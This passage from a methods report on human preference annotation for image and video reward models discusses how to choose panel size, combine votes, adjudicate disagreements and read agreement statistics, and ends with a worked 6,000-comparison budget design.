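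The evidence on the other side has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues use automatic scores trained on ordinary preferences, so the scores would hardly reflect a loss of unusual styles.

Even perfectly accurate votes can narrow a generator's style. Suppose 75% of people prefer a polished style, 25% prefer a rough one, and the generator initially produces both equally often. The Bradley–Terry gap between the styles is log 3, or about 1.1 points. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original generator, the ideal tuned generator produces the two styles in the ratio 3^(1/β) to 1. That is 3 to 1 for β = 1 and 243 to 1 for β = 0.2. If a filter made the split look like 95–5, the ratios would be 19 to 1 and about 2.5 million to 1. Filtering therefore makes the narrowing worse, but tuning hard enough towards a single score would almost eliminate the minority's style even without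 filtering. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) presents a method for keeping outputs varied while tuning on reward models such as HPSv2.

### Video generators and the spread of opinion

Recent work on video is divided in a similar way. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces contested ratings. Four people rated each of 8,799 videos on nine criteria. The researchers trust a set of ratings if all four agree, or if only one differs and by no more than a point. They train a scoring model on the trusted ratings and use its predictions in place of the others.

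Zhai and colleagues then tuned three video generators with reward models trained on the raw or the recalculated ratings. The recalculated ratings raised the average over seven measures, including motion smoothness and spatial relations, by 1.4 points for Wan2.1, 1.9 for CogVideoX and 2.1 for ModelScope. Subject consistency got worse for two of the three generators. The average gains are fairly uniform, but the reward model learns only from videos that people agree about, and may have little basis for scoring the others.

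The reward model in this project predicts a distribution of scores, but its training target for each video is one fixed score per quality dimension, which no longer shows how much the raters disagreed. The loss is lowest when the predicted distribution has no spread, although the researchers say the distribution captures the uncertainty in human preferences.

*VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, keeps difficult pairs and collects human labels for them. In a trial with 200 such pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time, so annotators labelled all 9,146 pairs. The training method also needed written explanations, which Gemini supplied. The developers kept an explanation only if it matched the human choice and the reasons the annotator had selected. This left 4,436 examples, so training excluded more than half of the difficult pairs and kept those on which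 Gemini could reproduce the human judgment.

*TasteRoute* (2026), which chooses a video generator to suit each user, collects judgments of quality and taste separately. Nine annotators, five of them professional video creators, first judged whether each video was acceptable under a shared rubric, then ranked the videos by personal preference. The researchers deliberately did not train the annotators to align their preferences. They also never pooled the acceptability judgments, so one person could rank a video that another had rejected.

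Other researchers try to make the reward model represent disagreement among raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution of rewards, which can have several peaks. In tests on text, the predicted distributions had several peaks more often when human ratings were more divided.

Such a model needs more than pairwise choices to learn from. Suppose people's scores for an image follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that image a beats image b is

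Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ).

Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so a 75–25 split could reflect a small difference in quality with little spread or a large difference with a wide spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves the ambiguity by adding coarse quality labels for individual outputs. These labels set the scale, which comparisons alone cannot determine.

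## Choosing, sizing and combining a panel of raters

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of judgments has to decide who makes them, how many people judge each pair, and how to turn their votes into a label. Asking three people about every pair makes each label more reliable but covers a third as many pairs. The better choice depends mainly on whether the labels will train a model or test one.

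### More votes or more pairs

Suppose that raters share a preference on every pair and each errs independently 25% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156.

Taking the majority of three votes instead of a single vote lowers the error rate from 25% to 15.6%, but the label costs three times as much. On close pairs, a label with error rate η is worth (1 − 2η)² of an error-free label, so a single vote is worth 0.25 and a majority of three is worth 0.47. Three single votes on different pairs are worth 0.75 together. The next table extends this calculation, which is not from a published paper. It assumes that all raters are equally accurate and that the two images in each pair are about equally likely to be the better one.

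| Error rate of one vote | Error rate of a majority of three | Value of three votes on one pair | Value of three votes on three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.97 | 2.43 |
| 12.5% | 4.3% | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| 25% | 15.6% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

If preparing new pairs costs nothing, as the table assumes, they are a better use of the budget than extra votes on existing pairs at every error rate, though their advantage shrinks as raters become less accurate. At an error rate of 25%, taking the majority of three votes becomes better value once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a vote. Preparation is unlikely to cost that much for images, but it could for long videos.

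Research on other kinds of labels mostly favours spreading votes across more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each additional vote on an item improves predictions about a panel's labels. On three datasets of emotions in conversation, the second additional vote helped only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In simulations of 15 budgets, spreading votes across items beat concentrating them on fewer items every time, and the difference was significant in 14 cases.

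The main evidence for repeating labels comes from *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022), which trained classifiers on handwritten digits with controlled amounts of label noise. As the noise increased, repeating labels became more important relative to adding new examples. The table shows the same trend, but repeating labels never becomes the better choice there. It may become better in real training because a network can memorise wrong labels, an effect the calculation leaves out. Bertram and colleagues suggest collecting few labels per example early in training and more later.

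The closest test with preferences is in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chatbots that play characters. Three annotators judged each pair of replies. The researchers trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all the votes, or on one randomly chosen vote per pair. They tested both models that score each reply separately and models that compare the two replies directly.

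| Training labels | Separate scores, tested on single votes | Separate scores, tested on unanimous pairs | Direct comparison, tested on single votes | Direct comparison, tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All votes | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random vote per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

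One random vote per pair worked about as well as unanimous labels and would have cost a third as much to collect. The researchers didn't spend the savings on new pairs, so the experiment probably understates the case for single votes. Each unanimous label may still have been more useful than a single vote, because the unanimous training set did about as well with fewer pairs. The researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. For decisions about when a chatbot should create a picture unasked, they kept only labels that several reviewers agreed on.

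### What test sets need

In the same table, training seems to achieve little when the test labels are single votes, but adds about four to six points on unanimous pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* concludes that test sets need several reviewers per pair. By contrast, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to find the better of two classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels is to collect one label each for as many items as possible.

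An example helps reconcile the two. Suppose two reward models disagree on 20% of pairs, and one identifies the raters' shared preference five percentage points more often than the other. A developer has 3,000 test votes, each with a 25% chance of being wrong.

| Test set | Expected lead of the better model | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, one vote each | 2.5 points | 0.8 points | 3.1 |
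| 1,000 pairs, majority of three | 3.4 points | 1.4 points | 2.4 |

The majority labels make the lead look larger but make it less certain which model is better. Testing only on unanimous pairs exaggerates the difference further, because it leaves out the pairs that are hard for any model to predict.

The same reasoning applies to ranking generators. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which studies human ratings of machine translation, measures how likely a repeated study is to rank the systems in the same order. Studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings each on half as many documents.

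Single votes still can't show how well raters agree or how accurate a perfect predictor could be. Their advantage also depends on errors being independent, which they are not if a rater has persistent habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates tests that compare models, with and without modelling each rater's behaviour across items. Including that behaviour raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for a dataset of conversations and from 9 to 20 for one on toxic language. The results came from two different ways of modelling the raters, so the increases are not directly comparable. But in both cases, treating raters as interchangeable underestimated how many were needed.

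### Paying for experts or for more people

Professionals cost more per judgment, so hiring them usually means buying fewer labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examines this tradeoff for training language models, with good labels priced at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels was best with a budget of $64 or less, and a mixture was best between $64 and $1,024. Above $1,024, buying only good labels was best, because there were then enough of them to train the model almost fully. These thresholds depend on the prices and the task.

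If ordinary raters err on 25% of close pairs, a label from a professional who never errs is worth only four of theirs. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify paying the professional more than four times as much per label. The *TASTE* designers earned at least 12 times as much per comparison as the crowd workers who compared videos. Paying that much more makes sense only if professionals' preferences differ from other people's and the developer has a reason to follow the professionals'.

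The number of raters matters as well as the number of judgments. In *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), eight doctors repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers hid the parts of each image that a doctor hadn't looked at and used the resulting images to train models that grade lung disease.

| Doctors whose gaze was used | Training images | Gain in F1, a measure of accuracy |
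|---|---|---|
| One (average of eight models) | 680–720 | 1.9 points |
| Three residents | 2,120 | 5.9 points |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | 5.4 points |
| Four radiologists and one resident | 3,541 | 5.3 points |
| All eight | 5,685 | 7.5 points |

A panel of three doctors achieved 73% to 80% of the gain from a panel of eight, depending on the measure. Larger panels also produced more training images, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of adding people. The number of images doesn't fully explain the gains, though, because the five-doctor panels had about two thirds more images than the three residents and gained no more. The study concerns where doctors look, not what they conclude, so it is only indirect evidence about panels that judge preferences.

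### Majorities, vote shares and weighted votes

When several people have judged a pair, the simplest label is the majority's choice. This works well if the minority made mistakes, but if people really disagree, it exaggerates the majority's lead. If 70% of people prefer image A, the majority of a five-person panel will choose it about 84% of the time. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.6 between the two images' scores, although the correct gap is 0.85.

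Vote shares avoid this distortion. Any one share may be far from 70%, since five people would vote 5–0 for image A about 17% of the time, but over many similar pairs the shares average about 70%, as do single votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward models to match the annotators' split on each pair. One of its text datasets has four votes per pair, two from crowd workers and two from experts. A share can therefore only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and weighting the votes equally treats the experts' opinions as interchangeable with the crowd workers'.

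Vote shares are also useful when raters share a preference and disagree only because some make mistakes, since a 3–0 vote is more trustworthy than a 2–1 vote. If each rater errs 25% of the time, taking the margin into account raises the value of three votes on one close pair from 0.47 to 0.52.

A further option is to trust some raters more than others. If rater k has a known error rate η_k, the best weight for that person's vote is

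w_k = log( (1 − η_k) / η_k ).

Three raters with error rates of 10%, 25% and 40% would have weights of 2.2, 1.1 and 0.4, so the first outvotes the other two together. This is correct because a simple majority vote would be wrong 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the first rater alone.

Developers seldom know raters' error rates in advance, but a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates them from the votes. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and counts how often each rater disagrees with them. It then reweights the votes, updates the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. For questions such as whether a hand is malformed, it estimates each rater's misses and false alarms separately, so it can account for strict and lenient raters. The method needs several votes on many of the items.

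Crowd-BT, from 2013, applies a similar idea to comparisons. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater an error rate:

P(rater k prefers a to b) = (1 − η_k) σ(r_a − r_b) + η_k σ(r_b − r_a).

The method estimates the scores and the error rates together. It can use pairs that only one person judged, as long as those images also appear in other comparisons.

Weighting raters' votes helps little when the raters are about equally good. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) compares plain and weighted majority votes using ten simulated labelers and a budget of 15,000 labels. With fairly accurate labelers and five votes per image, the plain majority was wrong on 0.86% of images and the weighted majority on 0.83%, a difference smaller than the stated margins of error.

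Both weighted methods can give badly wrong results when raters' tastes differ. In the earlier example, where 70% of people prefer light screens and 30% prefer dark ones, Dawid and Skene's method would treat the light screens as correct and estimate an error rate near 100% for the people who like dark screens. Those people's votes would get negative weights, so a vote for a dark screen would count as evidence for the light one. Crowd-BT would do much the same. A developer can detect this by looking for raters with estimated error rates well above 50%, since careless raters usually end up near 50%.

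### Settling a split by discussion

Adjudication replaces the vote with a discussion or with the verdict of a more senior rater. Medical researchers often use it to create a reference standard. In 2018, Krause and colleagues compared two ways of grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Retinal specialists discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, while ophthalmologists graded the images separately and their majority grade was used. The majority grade detected about 84% of the cases that the specialists' consensus rated as moderate or worse. Many of the discrepancies involved microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to overlook.

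These results are good evidence that a majority can miss real signs of disease. They are weaker evidence that discussion helps, because the specialists might have found more microaneurysms than the ophthalmologists even without talking to one another. Discussion could plausibly help, though, since one person can point out a bulge for the others to check.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenVideoLens*, use a senior verdict for generated videos. Seven graduate students judged 400 videos on 15 aspects, such as whether the shadows were consistent and whether objects interacted plausibly. For each video and aspect, the researchers calculated

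m = |yes votes − no votes| / all valid votes.

If m was 0.20 or less, two experts decided. When all seven students answered, this rule sent only 4–3 splits to the experts and accepted a 5–2 majority. The experts could see the earlier votes, so their verdicts were not independent evidence. An expert who sees that four of seven people found a fault may look harder for it, or may defer to them. Zou and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 but do not say whether they calculated it before or after the experts' review.

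Even when the question is which picture people prefer, discussion can correct oversights. A rater who hadn't noticed a sixth finger may change their choice once someone points it out. But raters may also give way to a confident colleague, and the record would look the same in both cases. If a panel splits 3–2 over a color scheme and then agrees after discussion, the recorded preference changes from 60% to 100%, although a new panel would probably split again.

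A developer could keep the benefit of discussion without the pressure to agree by letting raters share only what they noticed ("the left hand has six fingers") and then having them vote again in private. The developer could also test whether discussion improved the labels by checking whether the second votes predict the choices of people outside the panel better than the first votes do. No published experiment on generated images appears to have made this comparison.

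### Extra raters where people disagree

Asking more people only when the first few disagree saves votes. Suppose two people judge each pair and a third votes only if they differ. The result always matches a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. If each rater independently errs 25% of the time, the first two differ on 37.5% of pairs, so each pair needs an average of about 2.4 votes instead of 3. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* reports a similar benefit from a method that stops collecting votes once the estimated confidence in a label is high enough. In its simulations, the method labeled about 23% to 50% more examples with the same budget, depending on the setting.

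Three recent projects use different triggers for the extra votes.

Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) had three annotators rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well each of the 40,000 images in the *EvalMuse-40K* dataset matched its prompt. If the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, they collected up to three more and averaged them all. The extra scores make the average more precise, but the average does not show the disagreement, since three scores of 1 and three of 5 give the same label as six scores of 3.

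Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, apply a similar rule to videos meant to show what happens next in a scene, such as an apple falling from a branch. Fifteen annotators scored reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal, with at least two people per video. If two scores were more than one point apart, or three scores spanned more than two points, the video received further ratings until it had at least four. The researchers kept all the original scores.

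*CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that judges how well a photograph has been cropped. The researchers used votes from five AI judges to set how many people to ask about each pair of crops. The judges compared 106,995 pairs and could also call a pair equivalent. Their votes didn't count towards the label, and the human annotators didn't see them.

| Votes of the AI judges | Human annotators at first | After one more vote if they disagree | Error rate if each person errs 25% of the time |
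|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 3 | 15.6% |
| 4–1 or 3–1–1 | 4 | 5 | 10.4% |
| 3–2 or 2–2–1 | 6 | 7 | 7.1% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, ignores ties and assumes that people find all pairs equally difficult. Under that assumption, the pairs on which the AI judges agreed would have the least reliable labels. The design makes sense only if people also find those pairs easier. That is likely for an obvious cropping error such as a missing head, but less certain for subtle matters of composition, where all five AI judges could share a bias. Sheng and colleagues could test this by giving a random sample of the unanimous pairs to seven people.

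### Why re-annotation and screening raise agreement

Extra votes also make agreement harder to interpret. Suppose two people judge each pair, and two more judge it if the first two differ. If each person has an error rate of 25%, the first two votes agree on 62.5% of pairs, a kappa of 0.25. When the extra votes are included, the average agreement per pair rises to 79%, a kappa of 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives more weight to pairs with more votes, would be about 0.39.

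The additional votes have not made any rater more accurate. Some of the first disagreements happened by chance, and more votes make those pairs look less divided. Some of the first agreements also happened by chance, but nobody rechecks them. A new panel that judged the same pairs once would still have a kappa of about 0.25.

*WorldReasonBench* reports agreement only after this kind of re-annotation. Alpha was 0.72 for reasoning and 0.65 for both consistency and visual appeal, and the ICCs for averaged scores were 0.94, 0.90 and 0.90, respectively. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these alphas would produce such high ICCs only with five or six ratings per video, but the published counts work out at about 3.3. With 3.3 ratings, the reliability for reasoning would be about 0.90, not 0.94, and even that may be too high because re-annotation may have raised alpha. Wu and colleagues could show whether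 it did by publishing the agreement between the first two ratings of each video.

Screening raters can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, gave 210 people a trial before the main task and disqualified those whose answers differed greatly from the majority's. Of the 198 who remained, 170 annotated and 28 inspected the results. The inspectors checked 20% of the data, and annotators relabelled anything that differed significantly from the inspectors' judgment.

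The screening probably had a modest effect because only 12 people left. If, for example, the remaining 198 agreed with one another on 70% of pairs and the 12 agreed with other people on only 40%, agreement among all 210 would have been about 67%. The later inspections could have changed more, since they pulled the labels towards the views of 28 people. Neither step could distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual taste.

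The entry test for HPDv3 has the same weakness, but more severely. Ma and colleagues report that the artists who supplied its answers had a "convergence rate" of 80%. If this means that an artist gave the accepted answer 80% of the time, a typical artist on that panel would fail the test more than a third of the time.

Questions with known answers and blind repeats are a better basis for screening, because a careful rater with unusual taste can pass both.

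### A worked design for 6,000 judgments

Suppose a developer wants to adapt an existing reward model to professional designers' preferences and has the budget for 6,000 comparisons. The following design is this report's own proposal for one reasonable way to allocate them. It assumes a kappa of 0.25 between designers, as in *DesignPref*.

If twenty designers each make 300 comparisons, each of them works for two hours at the *TASTE* average of 24 seconds per comparison. The total cost is about $3,600, at about 60 cents per comparison. Five designers could make the same 6,000 comparisons in eight hours each, but the results would depend heavily on those five people.

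| Purpose | Pairs | Votes per pair | Total judgments | Judgments per designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Comparing versions of the reward model | 600 | 1 | 600 | 30 |
| Measuring agreement and finding contested pairs | 200 | 9 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Blind repeats of pairs from the nine-person panels | – | – | 400 | 20 |
| Checks with a known answer | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

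Most of the budget goes on single votes. If all the disagreement came from independent errors, the 3,000 training votes would be worth about 750 error-free labels on close pairs. Grouped into majorities of three, the same votes would cover 1,000 pairs and be worth about 470 error-free labels. The 600 test pairs should come from prompts that don't appear in the training set. Many pairs in each part should come from the generator the developer wants to tune, because agreement on mixed sources could be misleadingly high.

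The nine-person panels rotate, so any two designers share about 38 of the 200 pairs. If fixed groups rated separate batches, it would be hard to tell whether an unusual result came from the group or the batch. Designers must choose one image but can tick a box if they had to guess, which helps identify pairs that look equally good to them. With 200 pairs, kappa would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.04 to ±0.06, depending on how the disagreement is distributed among the pairs. This margin reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of pairs, so the full interval must also allow for the choice of designers.

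The repeats come late in the session, with the two images swapped. If designers agree with themselves on 75% of the repeats, their self-agreement has a kappa of 0.50. The earlier formula for repeated judgments then gives a kappa of about 0.5, give or take at least 0.13, between designers who always judged consistently. That would be good evidence of stable differences in taste. Waiting several weeks before the repeats would make the test stronger, since designers may remember some of their choices after two hours. Twenty repeats are too few to judge any one designer.

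Each check uses two images that are the same except for an obvious fault in one. Before the work starts, the developer decides to exclude anyone who answers fewer than eight of the ten checks correctly. A designer who guesses has a 5% chance of passing, and one who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance. The developer doesn't exclude anyone for disagreeing with the majority.

With nine-person panels, the developer also doesn't need to adjudicate disagreements for most purposes. The developer can train and test on the vote shares, and use discussion only for factual questions, such as whether a requested word is spelled correctly.

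A report on the project should include

- how the developer recruited the designers, their experience and pay, the exact question and instructions, and the time they took
- how many designers started, how many the developer excluded and why, and the level of agreement with and without them
- the number of votes per pair in each part of the data, and how many panel pairs split 9–0, 8–1 and so on down to 5–4
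- agreement among the original votes, before any discussion or extra ratings, with the name of the coefficient and an interval that allows for the choice of both designers and pairs
- the designers' agreement with themselves and the delay before the repeats
- whether each accuracy figure for the reward model refers to single votes or to panel majorities
- every individual vote, with an anonymous code for the designer, the positions of the images and the time taken.

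The individual votes are the most useful item on this list because they let other researchers calculate a different coefficient, test another way of combining votes, or check whether a few designers account for most of the disagreement.
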